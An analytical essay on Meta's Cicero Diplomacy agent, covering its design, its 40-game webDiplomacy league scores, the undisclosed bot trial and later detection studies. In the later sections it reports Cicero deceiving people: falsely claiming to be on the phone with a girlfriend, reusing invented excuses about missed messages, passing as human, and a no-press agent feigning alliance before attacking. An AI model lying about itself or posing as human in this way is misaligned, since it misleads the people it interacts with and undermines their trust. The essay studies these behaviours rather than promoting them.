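# CICERO's results on webDiplomacy.net and the claim of human-level play

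## The game, the agent and the online league

Cicero is an AI agent that Meta (2022) presented as the first to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and fight for territory on a map of Europe. Meta based this claim on 40 games against people in an online league, where Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

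The team published its evidence in *Science* in December 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent and the league. A supplement with the same title (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules of play, the engineering and a score for every opponent. The same team wrote both, though the citations list different names. "Human-level" is Meta's own term, and how much it means depends on who the human players were and what kind of Diplomacy they were playing.

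### The rules of Diplomacy

Each player commands one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power can maintain one army or fleet for each supply centre it holds, so a player who captures a centre can usually build a unit and one who loses a centre may have to disband one. Russia starts with four centres and everyone else with three, which leaves 12 unclaimed. A player who reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Solo victories like this are fairly rare. Most games end in an agreed draw or, in tournaments, at a fixed date, when a scoring rule divides the score among the players. The only element of chance is which power each player is assigned at the start.

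Play begins in 1901, and each year has a spring and an autumn turn. Before each turn the players talk. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) sets aside 30 minutes for this before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Players may say anything, including lies, and no agreement is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so they must choose their own moves before seeing whether an ally has kept a promise. They may not talk while beaten units retreat, or in winter, when they build and disband units.

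In online games, pairs of players exchange private messages instead of talking privately in person. Diplomacy with unrestricted private messaging is called full-press. In the no-press version, players submit orders without exchanging messages.

Players need allies because of how the game settles fights. All units have the same strength, and only one can stand in a region at a time. Suppose a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy. The two are equally strong, so neither moves. But another unit next to Burgundy, even one belonging to a different player, can give up its own move to support the French attack. If England has an army in Belgium and orders it to support the move from Marseilles to Burgundy, the attack has a strength of two and the German army has to leave.

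England has used its army's turn to help France, so France probably had to offer something in return. The deal can fail in several ways. The support counts only for the exact move that England names, so England wastes the order if France sends its army elsewhere. The English player may have agreed just to be polite and may use the army for something else. Or Germany may hear of the plan and attack Belgium from the Ruhr, which cancels the support even if the attack fails. France's success in Burgundy therefore depends on both what the English player orders and what that player tells Germany.

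### Why the opponents had to be people

Programs for chess and Go became strong largely through self-play, in which a program plays an enormous number of games against copies of itself and learns from the results. In finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play algorithms provably converge, given enough computing power, on a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average.

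Diplomacy offers no such guarantee, because a player's result depends on allies. Copies of one program can settle on conventions that work well among themselves and badly with anyone else. Language makes this worse. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier negotiation experiments in which programs that trained together completed their tasks in a language people could not interpret. Conventions can also diverge without language. In no-press Diplomacy, the team's self-play algorithm was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but played poorly in games with several people, whose ways of forming alliances it had never learned.

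The same problem undermines any attempt to measure an agent like Cicero against other programs. Brown and colleagues ran simulated games against programs that imitated human players. An agent's score rose with the number of messages it sent, while their content had no visible effect, so an agent could do very well just by sending more of them. The team therefore needed to test Cicero with people, but Brown and colleagues call many further tests of this kind logistically difficult and impractical. That is why they compared versions of Cicero's components mostly in simulation, and why so much of the evidence comes from 40 games with people.

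### How Cicero works

Researchers had been building Diplomacy agents for several decades before Cicero. Early agents negotiated through structured protocols, for instance by proposing or accepting an alliance or a specific order. Later agents used neural networks to play the no-press game, and by 2022 the best of them had reached expert level. Cicero's novelty was combining this kind of play with free conversation in ordinary English, using two main parts, a planner and a language model.

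The planner first predicts what people in the other six seats would order, given the board and their conversations with Cicero. It then adjusts the prediction towards moves that would benefit each player, while keeping it close to what people tend to do, and picks the move for Cicero that does best against the adjusted prediction. The adjustment matters because false messages can easily mislead a model that only imitates people. In one test position, an imitation model playing England gave about a 94% probability to carrying an army to Norway. Russia then sent a message thanking England for agreeing to carry it to Belgium, which England had never agreed to do, and the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games such thanks nearly always follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as proof of one. The planner judges positions using estimates from self-play that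 penalised straying too far from human behaviour. It runs again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero plays the latest plan. It considers messages only for their effect on the current turn's moves, and does not model how a conversation might build or spoil a relationship over a whole game.

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team took a model trained on internet text and trained it further on 40,408 games with dialogue from webDiplomacy.net, containing about 12.9 million messages. On its own, such a model can only write what a typical player might write. To tie messages to plans, the team labelled each training message with an intent, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. During a game, the planner supplies the intent instead. If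 the intent has France moving into Burgundy with English help, the model drafts a message asking England for that help. Cicero's own half of the intent is the move it plans to make, which keeps its messages largely honest but could also warn a neighbour of an attack. A set of 16 classifiers then checks the drafts for nonsense, and in live games it rejected 53% of them. Other filters reject messages that contradict the intent or would probably hurt Cicero's position by revealing a plan. Some mistakes still get through. In one test game Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

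### The conditions of the league

Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It had been trained to talk using games played by people on the same site. Those games came in many formats, but the league used only blitz, which allows five minutes of negotiation per turn, a third of the board game's usual allowance. Games ended no later than the end of the game year 1908. If nobody had won outright, each player's score depended on how many supply centres they held.

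A full eight-year game had 16 rounds of negotiation, two per year, lasting at most 80 minutes in total, and players could finish a game within two hours. Cicero played 40 games over about 72 hours and sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 per game. Brown and colleagues give an average of 128, and Meta rounds the figure to 130 on its page about the league. In a full-length game, that is roughly eight messages per round to six other players.

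The fast pace of blitz games was a problem for Cicero as well as for the human players. Normally, any incoming message made Cicero abandon its current reply and start again, and in blitz the messages came so fast that it might never have finished one. The team ran each of the six conversations on its own machine, handled the orders on another, and let only messages from the player Cicero was replying to interrupt the reply. Most answers then took 15 to 30 seconds.

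The team also fitted Cicero to the league's format by overriding what it had learned from the training games about when to send messages. The average player on the site sends few messages, while the top 5% send almost two and a half times as many per turn. So the team had Cicero try to contact every other player at the start of each turn for the first two years of a game, and later whenever its plan involved direct cooperation with someone.

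The site hid usernames during play, so players could not tell from a name whether they had met an opponent before. Until the research was over, Meta did not tell anyone that these particular games included an AI agent. Cicero also entered the league's eight-game tournament, which had 21 participants.

A commentary in Communications of the ACM describes Cicero's opponents as a mixture of professionals and amateurs. Each game had six human players, so there were 240 human seats over the 40 games, and 82 people filled them. In the list of players that Brown and colleagues published, 37 people played Cicero exactly once, while 18 played it five times or more and took 129 of the 240 seats. Two of those 18 played it 11 times.

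## How Cicero scored and ranked over 40 games

### How the league divided the score

In the league, a solo victory earned the winner 100% of the score and left the other six players with nothing. In every other game, the players split the 100% by sum-of-squares scoring. This rule squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all seven squares:

score = c² ÷ (c₁² + c₂² + … + c₇²)

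Here c is the player's own number of centres, and c₁ to c₇ are the numbers for all seven players. Suppose a game stops with the 34 centres split 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0. The squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100 ÷ 238, or 42.0%.

| Supply centres | Square | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 42.0% |
| 8 | 64 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 36 | 15.1% |
| 5 | 25 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 9 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7% |
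| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Squaring favours the large powers. The leader in this example holds 29% of the centres and takes 42% of the score. If the leader captures one centre from the player who has three, the leader's score rises to 47.6% and that player's drops to 1.6%.

A player's score also depends on how the others divide the rest of the map. Eight centres are worth 36% if the other six players have four or five each, but only about 18% if one rival has 16. A player can therefore raise their score by holding back a runaway leader as well as by gaining centres.

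### More than double the average

Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero's mean score over the 40 games was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's six opponents shared the remaining 74.2%, an average of 12.4% each. Any player who averages more than 25% has more than double the average of the other six, who must average less than 12.5%.

Cicero's average score of 25.83% narrowly cleared the threshold for Meta's "more than double" claim. Added up over 40 games, the margin was about 33 percentage points, so a score 34 points lower in a single game would have made the claim false.

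Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% in the long run. This equal share is a steadier baseline than the opponents' average, which falls whenever Cicero's rises. Cicero scored 1.8 times the equal share, which is still a large margin. People usually cite the comparison with the opponents instead, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) does. That paper covers later games against forewarned players.

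Cicero's average is slightly less than the score of the player who came second with eight centres in the example above. You can't tell from the average how often Cicero came first. A player could average 25% by winning ten games solo and finishing the other 30 with no centres, or by repeatedly coming second with a score of about 25%.

The 12.4% is an average over the 240 human seats, so someone who played Cicero 11 times counts 11 times. If each of the 82 people counts once, the average drops to 10.8%, because the regulars did better than the occasional players. The 18 people who played Cicero at least five times averaged 14.4% per seat, and the other 64 averaged 10.0%. Cicero's score was 1.8 times the regulars' average.

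### Where Cicero ranked

In the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero ranks 10th out of 83 players, which puts it in the top 12%. The "top 10%" in Meta's announcement is correct only if everyone who played just one game is left out.

The supplement gives Cicero's rank among all 83 competitors and among the 19 who played at least five games. The other rows in this table come from counting entries in the supplement's list.

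| Minimum games | Competitors, including Cicero | Cicero's place | Place as a share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12.0% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 8.7% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 8.8% |
| 4 | 24 | 3rd | 12.5% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 10.5% |

Leaving out the 37 people who played once makes sense because one game of Diplomacy measures skill very poorly. Their scores ranged from zero to 49%, with thirteen scoring zero and six beating Cicero's average. A player with 40 games, however good or bad, could hardly have averaged either extreme.

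Results from a few games can be misleading. In December 2022, Meta's researchers answered questions on Reddit under the name MetaAI_Official, and a league player who claimed to be generally bad at Diplomacy joined the discussion. This player had done better than Cicero twice and lost to it once.

Excluding players with only one game improves Cicero's rank slightly, from the top 12% to the top 9%, because it removes six of the nine people above Cicero but only 31 of the 73 below. The "top 10%" claim holds only with a minimum of two or three games, and Cicero falls just outside with a minimum of one, four or five. Among 19 competitors, only the winner can be in the top 10%. Whether Cicero falls just inside or just outside the top 10% matters little, because it ranks in the top eighth at every one of these cut-offs.

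The ranking also slightly favours Cicero. It covers only games that Cicero played, so every person on the list played against Cicero, while Cicero never played against itself. This lowered the typical human player's score by about two percentage points per game, from an equal share of 14.3% to the 12.4% that people averaged. The effect is small compared with Cicero's lead over most of the field.

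Three people who played more than one game ranked above Cicero. One averaged 27.5% over two games and another 30.35% over four, but these are small samples. The third averaged 35.05% over 11 games that all included Cicero, more than nine points above Cicero's own average. The other person who played 11 games averaged 16.6%.

### The tournament Cicero won

Cicero came first in the league's eight-game tournament. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the 21 participants could each play at most six games and were ranked by their average score in their best three.

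Under this rule, a player's bad games don't count if they have three better ones. Someone who scores 45%, 40% and 35% in three games and 0% in three others averages 20% but gets a tournament score of 40%. A player who scores 30% in all six games has a higher average but ranks lower. The rule therefore rewards taking risks. It also rewards playing often, because only people who play more than three games can drop their worst results.

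Few participants can have had that advantage. The six busiest participants played at least five games each, so they filled at least 30 of the 56 seats in the eight games. The other 15 shared at most 26 seats, fewer than two each on average. Cicero therefore won on its best three results from at most six games, and most of the other participants had played too few games to benefit from the rule. The win is respectable, but it is much weaker evidence than the 40-game average.

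Some coverage confused the 40 games with the short tournament, which Cicero won. GamesRadar described the 40 games and then called Cicero the overall tournament winner, with an average more than double that of "some of its 82 opponents". Over the 40 games, Cicero ranked 10th, or second among the regulars. Its score was more than double the opponents' average, which is a stronger result than doubling the score of some of them.

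### How much could be luck

Forty games is a small sample because Diplomacy scores vary so much. The team had wanted to test Cicero in games with 24-hour turns. MetaAI_Official explained that one such game can take months, so they could not collect enough. Switching to five-minute turns made 40 games possible.

Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error for the 25.8%. Estimating one requires an assumption about the standard deviation of single-game scores, which measures how widely they vary around their average. A value of 20 to 25 points seems reasonable. The team's simulated games, which also ended in 1908, allow a rough check. In one set of 280 games, a weakened version of Cicero happened to average the same 25.8%, plus or minus 1.5 points. The team does not define that margin, but if it is a standard error (the typical error of an average), single-game scores had a standard deviation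 of about 25 points (1.5 × √280).

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games. For Cicero's 40 games:

- with a spread of 20 points, 20 ÷ √40 = 3.2 points
- with a spread of 25 points, 25 ÷ √40 = 4.0 points

The 95% range for Cicero's long-run average against the same field, about two standard errors in each direction, is about 18% to 34% on the wider assumption and about 20% to 32% on the narrower one. Both ranges could be somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the games as independent even though many of the same people played repeatedly.

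Cicero's score was about three standard errors above the equal share of 14.3%, so luck alone is a poor explanation for its lead over the average player.

Cicero scored "more than double" its opponents' average in these 40 games, but the phrase is much less secure as a statement about its ability. Doubling their average takes a score of 25%, which is less than one point below Cicero's observed average, a gap well within the error. A long-run average of 18% would put Cicero at 1.3 times its opponents' score, and one of 34% would put it at about three times.

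The exact ranks are even less certain, because the human regulars played only five to 11 games each, and their averages have standard errors of roughly 6 to 11 points. The next regular below Cicero averaged 24.5% over six games, and a slightly better result in one of them would have put that player above Cicero.

The scores also can't show whether the person who averaged 35.05% was stronger than Cicero, because that player's lead is only a little more than one standard error of the difference between them. This person was probably well above the league's average, though, because 35.05% is around three standard errors above what the regulars scored as a group.

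### How strong the opponents were

A Diplomacy score depends on how strong the other players are. Weak players lose centres that stronger ones pick up, so scoring 25.8% would be much harder in a championship final than among beginners.

The league was somewhere in between, and very uneven. Of the 18 human regulars, nine averaged more than the equal share. Six averaged less than 6%, over five to eight games each. Some of those low averages may be bad luck, but with six such players out of 18, Cicero probably often had weak opponents to exploit. The stronger people in the league did too, and most of them still scored less than Cicero.

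To train the language model, the team had calculated Elo ratings for accounts on webDiplomacy.net. These ratings estimate a player's strength from past results. But the team's list of league results doesn't include ratings for Cicero's 82 opponents, so readers cannot tell from it how those opponents compared with the site's other players.

The remaining evidence is testimony from the Reddit session, where someone asked how Meta had made sure that Cicero faced a mix of skill levels. The league player who had twice done better than Cicero replied that the games had "a pretty wide range of skill" but probably nobody whom Diplomacy players would consider a top player. The player then remembered some people involved in playtesting and design, and called them pretty good. The player also described the format as very new and very niche, so even experienced opponents may have had little practice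 at it.

MetaAI_Official gave a compatible account, saying that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league and that it included both newcomers and experienced players with good results in other tournaments. Another team member credited "Markus", presumably the paper's co-author Markus Zijlstra, with much of the organising, including getting a good balance of players. Meta's team therefore helped choose the players, though nothing in either account suggests that it sought weak opponents.

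Against this mixed group, Cicero was clearly better than average. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* gets this about right when it says the agent "can beat many humans". Meta AI (2022) made a stronger claim in its announcement, calling Cicero a breakthrough towards AI that "has mastered these skills", meaning the use of language to negotiate, persuade and work with people. League scores cannot establish such mastery, because they combine negotiation with tactics and compare Cicero only with the people who happened to play.

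They also don't show that Cicero played at an expert's level. Showing that would take many games against players known to be experts. The most direct evidence is expert opinion, mainly about moves. The blogger Zvi watched a sample game between one person and six bots and judged the play "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy". One of the paper's authors, who had come third in that year's North American championship, objected in the comments and said that expert players generally considered the strategy and tactics extremely strong, "perhaps expert level".

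The two argued over a French attack on Belgium. The author consulted another expert, who thought the attack was a good move at least some of the time. Zvi, who had played only one tournament game of Diplomacy, added the objections to the post.

The author also pointed to a 200-game no-press tournament in January 2022, which the team's earlier agent Diplodocus won even though the players knew that each game included a bot. The win is good evidence of Diplodocus's tactical strength, some of which should carry over to Cicero. But Diplodocus did not have to communicate with other players, and the author reported that the same experts saw room for improvement in Cicero's dialogue.

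## Whether opponents noticed they were playing a bot

Cicero's opponents did not know that one of the seven players in their game was a program. webDiplomacy.net carried only a general notice that the site took part in AI research and that certain game modes let people play against AI agents. Bakhtin and colleagues revealed Cicero's participation to everyone after the research ended.

The presence of bots on webDiplomacy was public knowledge. In *AI bots on webDiplomacy* (2019), a thread on the site's forum, players discussed how to exploit them, and one player reported a solo victory in all three games against them. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes how Meta's researchers entered an earlier agent, SearchBot, in anonymous games on the site. But SearchBot played without messages. Cicero played its last league game in 2022, about seven weeks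 before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people would have expected a bot to negotiate in fluent English.

### Why Meta did not tell the players

Brown and colleagues didn't tell players about the bot because they wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as human in a blind test, and because they thought disclosure would make the scores unfair. Players who knew about a bot would probably try to find it, then favour it or refuse to work with it. Several players in the team's earlier no-press experiments said they had looked for the agent so that they could attack it, though they often couldn't tell it from the other players.

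Telling players that they face a bot matters much less in a two-player game than in one with several players, because they have no allies to recruit against it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) invited top players of a two-player version of Diplomacy to test its bot and told them exactly what they would be facing.

Zvi argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that anonymity also protected Cicero from betrayal. People hesitate to attack an ally partly because a betrayed human may spend the rest of the game taking revenge. A bot like Cicero is much less likely to retaliate, but opponents who took it for a person had to allow for the possibility. In the sample game Zvi watched, the one human player knew that all six opponents were bots, and did better after starting to ask what a bot would do. That player also had some luck, so the game does not prove the argument.

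Players who know a bot is present may still lose to it. Diplodocus won a no-press tournament against players who had been told a bot was taking part, but they still had to work out which player it was, and it sent no messages that could give it away.

The ethical objection is that people spent hours negotiating with a program without having agreed to do so. Meta's answer relied on the site's general notice and the steps its team took afterwards. The team informed all the participants, asked for consent before publishing their conversations and offered them direct contact with the researchers. Brown and colleagues point out that any manipulation was limited to plans in a board game. Asking for consent to publish doesn't make up for failing to ask people whether they wanted to take part, but the low stakes and the site's cooperation weaken the objection.

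Both were missing when University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, including some written as if by sexual assault survivors. Futurism's *Reddit Drama Escalates* quotes Reddit's top lawyer, who called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that neither the company nor the forum's moderators had known about it.

### One suspicion in 40 games

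Bakhtin and colleagues report that no player indicated in messages during the games that they believed an AI agent was present. In chat after a game, one player said they suspected that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead other players in the league to detect Cicero. The team concluded that Cicero had "passed as a human player" with 82 different people.

Cicero clearly was not so obviously a bot that players complained. But a player who suspected a bot had little reason to say so during a five-minute turn. Accusing an ally of being a bot could end the alliance, and a player who wanted to exploit a bot would do better to keep quiet. Most people also would not have been wondering whether they were playing a bot. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports a similar result on Reddit, where the Zurich researchers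 posted more than 1,700 comments and observed no forum members questioning whether a human had written them.

Some opponents may have known about Cicero without saying so. The comment about playtesters in MetaAI_Official's Reddit session doesn't make clear whether they had tested Cicero or only the league's format. Anyone who had tested Cicero would have had a good reason not to mention it in a game.

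A better test would have been to ask every player after each game which opponents they thought were bots. The players in the 240 human seats each faced Cicero and five other people, so their answers would have given 240 judgements of Cicero and, as a control, 1,200 of humans. Suppose players called Cicero a bot 15% of the time. If they also called humans bots 15% of the time, they could not tell the difference, but if the rate for humans was only 3%, they could sometimes detect Cicero. One suspicion in 40 games is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often players suspected human accounts.

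*More Victories, Less Cooperation* states that Meta asked players afterwards whether any opponent had been a computer. Bakhtin and colleagues report no answers to such a question. They report only that no in-game messages suggested players suspected a bot, and that one player raised the suspicion in post-game chat.

### Why Cicero's mistakes passed

Cicero made mistakes that might have exposed it as a bot. Diplomacy experts judged about 13% of its unfiltered draft messages in 126 test situations to be inconsistent with the state of the game. In a separate test, its filters caught 83% of nonsensical messages.

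Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that these errors raised little suspicion because players were short of time and people occasionally make similar mistakes. Both explanations are plausible. A player with five minutes to negotiate with six others and enter orders may well misread the map or forget a promise, and has little time to study anyone else's mistakes. The game's private conversations probably helped too, since players could not compare the messages Cicero sent them with those it sent to others.

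The number of messages Cicero sent would not have revealed that it was a bot either. It exchanged 292 messages with its opponents in an average game, and they sent somewhat more than half of them.

Jonathan May, who worked on *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, says of CICERO's messages in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." Players have little opportunity to pay that kind of attention in blitz games.

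Markus Zijlstra, the expert player on Meta's team, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that after going silent on an ally and making an unwelcome move, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time. He presumes that it learned this from people in the training games who had been silent for a while. Players often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly.

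Cicero's infrastructure once went down for ten minutes, and when Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) quote its reply as "I am on the phone with my [girlfriend]". The square brackets normally mean that the original wording was different, perhaps an abbreviation. They credit the example to Emily Dinan, a member of Meta's team, and do not say whether it came from one of the 40 league games.

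Park and colleagues call Cicero's false claim about a phone call a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have made the player trust Cicero more. Cicero's honesty controls were too narrow to prevent the claim, because they tied messages to the moves it planned and the claim didn't contradict any move.

### When players knew to look for a bot

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues told players in advance that a bot would be present and asked them to guess whether each opponent was human. Meta's results include no such guesses. Two to four people played in each of 24 games, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats.

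The researchers measured the guesses with an F-score, which combines two proportions. If bots are what the players are trying to detect, precision is the share of "bot" guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of actual bots that players find:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

People's average score for identifying Cicero, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The researchers concluded that people can identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly, and that it can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents may exist.

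The scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the opponents were bots. In a game with three people, each faces four bots and two other people. The table shows what different sets of guesses would score.

| Guesses in a three-person game | Bots found, out of 4 | People called bots, out of 2 | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is a bot | 4 | 2 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
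| Half of each group are bots, as with a coin toss | 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% | 0.57 |
| Three bots found, one person misjudged | 3 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Three bots found, nobody misjudged | 3 | 0 | 100% | 75% | 0.86 |

In a game with three people and four bots, a player who can't tell them apart and calls everyone a bot scores 0.80, higher than a player who finds three of the bots and mistakes one human for a bot. The same guess scores 0.91 with two people and 0.67 with four. Averaged over the study's 69 human seats, it would score between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how many games had two, three or four people.

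The reported scores therefore start at about the score a player would get by tossing a coin and end at about the score a player would get by calling everyone a bot. Players may have become better at telling bots from people, or just more willing to call anyone a bot. Returning players scored higher than first-timers, but experience could have taught them either to recognize bots or to expect that most of their opponents were bots.

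All this assumes that the researchers scored how well players detected bots. They give no formula, precision, recall or baseline, but the caption to their chart describes players "correctly identifying other players as Cicero", which suggests that they did. If they had scored the detection of humans instead, calling everyone a bot would score zero and 0.81 would be a strong result. The most useful missing figure is how often players mistook another person for a bot.

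In 42 survey responses from players, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs, 33% disagreed and the rest were neutral. According to *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed*, a November 2022 blog post, Mike Lewis of Meta's team said that in the team's internal games, even people who knew what clues to look for sometimes found the AI surprisingly hard to spot.

The 2024 study has better evidence that people could tell Cicero from a human at least some of the time. Players labelled their own messages as true or false, and marked as lies 273 of about 5,150 messages to Cicero (5%) and 45 of about 2,280 messages to other people (2%). (The researchers give lower rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent.) If players had no idea which opponent was Cicero, the two rates should have been closer, although players may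 have been reacting to how Cicero behaved without consciously identifying it.

People in the 2024 games had at least one clue that seems to have been unavailable to Cicero's opponents in the league. On average, they received about 25 messages from each copy of Cicero and only about 16 from each human opponent.

The difference in lying also supports Meta's expectation that people would treat a bot differently if they knew it was one. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held three to five of the seven seats, so the human players could hardly unite against a single bot.

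## What the short format tested, and how much negotiation contributed

### Five minutes for six conversations

A league player who spent one of the five minutes on orders had 40 seconds to read, think and type in each of the six conversations.

Cicero did not have to ration its attention like this, because its seven machines handled the conversations and the orders in parallel. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a machine with eight graphics processors, so if all seven were alike, Cicero used 56. It took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, but it could write to every player in the time a person might need to write to one or two.

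A commenter in the Sufficient Velocity forum thread *Facebook AI attains human-level in Diplomacy* wrote that live games normally allow 15 minutes per turn and that five minutes handicaps people "immensely". They suspected that Cicero would do significantly worse with more time. Li, Ng and colleagues note in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) that many online games are slower still, with rounds that can last 24 to 72 hours.

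Another commenter in the thread repeated Zvi's argument about how short turns affect trust. People don't have time to talk at length with everyone, so they talk most with the players they most want to work with, and a long conversation looks like a sign of friendship. Cicero could hold long conversations with all six other players at once, whatever it planned to do to them.

In an account that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, Markus Zijlstra of Meta's team recalls that Cicero stopped writing to a player once it had settled on a plan that the player would dislike. Its draft messages were honest about its plans and would have revealed an attack, so the filter that checks whether a message would hurt Cicero's position rejected them all. Cicero sometimes also stopped writing when an ally rejected its plan and proposed a worse one.

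Short turns probably made CICERO's later apology for missing a message easier to believe, though this is an untested inference. People holding six conversations in five minutes do miss messages, and they have a better excuse than someone with a whole day to answer.

More time would also help Cicero in some ways. To let Cicero keep up with blitz games, the team had it reuse plans between messages and write to each player without the latest news from its other conversations. Longer turns would make these shortcuts less necessary. But longer conversations would be a problem for the language model, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Those had to cover its messages with all six other players as well as the position and recent orders, so it would lose more information as the players talked more. The model also tended to imitate its own earlier messages,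 so one incoherent message made another more likely. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that longer negotiation periods could be harder for Cicero because players then negotiate in more detail.

### Stopping after 1908

According to the forum thread, 1908 is on the early side for an end date, but some major tournaments have used it.

The early finish makes solo victories rarer, because most powers start with three centres and would have to gain 15 more in eight years to win outright. It also changes when betraying an ally is advantageous. In a game with no fixed end, two successful allies eventually have to choose between sharing a draw and attacking each other for the win, and many games that stop in 1908 would end before that choice arises. However, everyone knows in advance which turn is the last, and a player who attacks an ally on that turn need not fear retaliation.

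Observers disagree about whether the end date helped Cicero. One forum commenter thought that people used to longer games probably don't play aggressively enough in an eight-year game. Another replied that the Diplomacy community knows how a fixed end changes strategy. A commenter on Zvi's post argued that the early end hurt Cicero, which played endgames well, and pointed out that the no-press tournament won by Diplodocus had no fixed end date. That is reasonable evidence that Meta's planning methods can handle long games, but Diplodocus did not have to keep up conversations.

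A longer game would probably have exposed Cicero's weaknesses in conversation more than its weaknesses in tactics. Cicero planned its messages only for the current turn and made no explicit judgement about whether another player was lying. A game of 30 or 40 turns, instead of at most 16, would give it many more occasions to overuse the excuse that it had missed a message, and would give a deceived ally more time to take revenge.

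### What conversation added

To separate the effect of Cicero's negotiation from that of its tactics, Bakhtin and colleagues counted support moves between players, calling a support coordinated if the other player made the supported move. They compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given before any conversation that turn. They also worked out what Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have ordered in the same positions.

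| Source of the orders | Coordinated support moves per game | Supports per game that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Cicero, before the turn's messages | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Cicero, after the turn's messages | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| Human players | 3.51 | 1.72 |

Talking during the turn raised Cicero's coordinated support moves by a quarter, which closed about a third of the gap to the human players. Cicero still coordinated less than its opponents but scored twice as much, so a good part of its advantage probably came from choosing better moves.

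These counts miss some of the effects of negotiation, though. The orders Cicero planned before a turn's messages already benefited from conversations in earlier turns. Many deals are also agreements to leave each other alone, which aren't counted because they involve no support, even though such a truce can be worth more than a supported attack. In one test position, Cicero was playing France and proposed to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85%, withdrew its own fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. When England refused, Cicero kept its armies where they were and attacked.

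The team also ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. One version of Cicero played against six identical opponents in 280 simulated games. In some matchups the opponents were imitation agents, which choose moves and messages as a strong human player might, and in others they were full copies of Cicero. An equal share of the score among seven players is 14.3%.

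| Version in the single seat | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| With the talkative blitz setting | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Without intents | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Neither sending nor using messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Judging positions from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |

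Against imitation agents, Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it sent no messages. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that such tests may be an unreliable guide to the quality of dialogue, so the drop may not show that negotiation wins games. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, and the imitation agents had learned to favor players simply for sending messages. With the setting it used in the league, Cicero sent about four times as many messages, and this alone raised its score to 50.4%.

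Removing the intents did no harm in these simulations, even though the intents clearly improved the messages. Diplomacy experts rated 37% of Cicero's messages particularly good with intents and 29% without them. The simulated games did not reflect this difference, so they are a poor measure of negotiating skill.

Copies of Cicero were harder to influence, and extra messages made almost no difference against them. An agent that neither sent nor used messages scored 10.5%, down from 14.3%. Replacing the model that judged positions with one trained only on human games, without self-play, cut the score to 8.2%. Conversation therefore mattered in these games, but strategic judgement mattered more. Human opponents may be somewhere in between in how easily messages influence them, since they notice who makes an effort to talk to them but also notice nonsense.

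An agent can achieve a lot through tactics when players cannot send messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes the tournament that Diplodocus won against 62 people, from beginners to experts. But players can also negotiate through their moves. Zijlstra recalls a no-press game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason, which he read as an offer of alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

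### Ten-minute games against forewarned players

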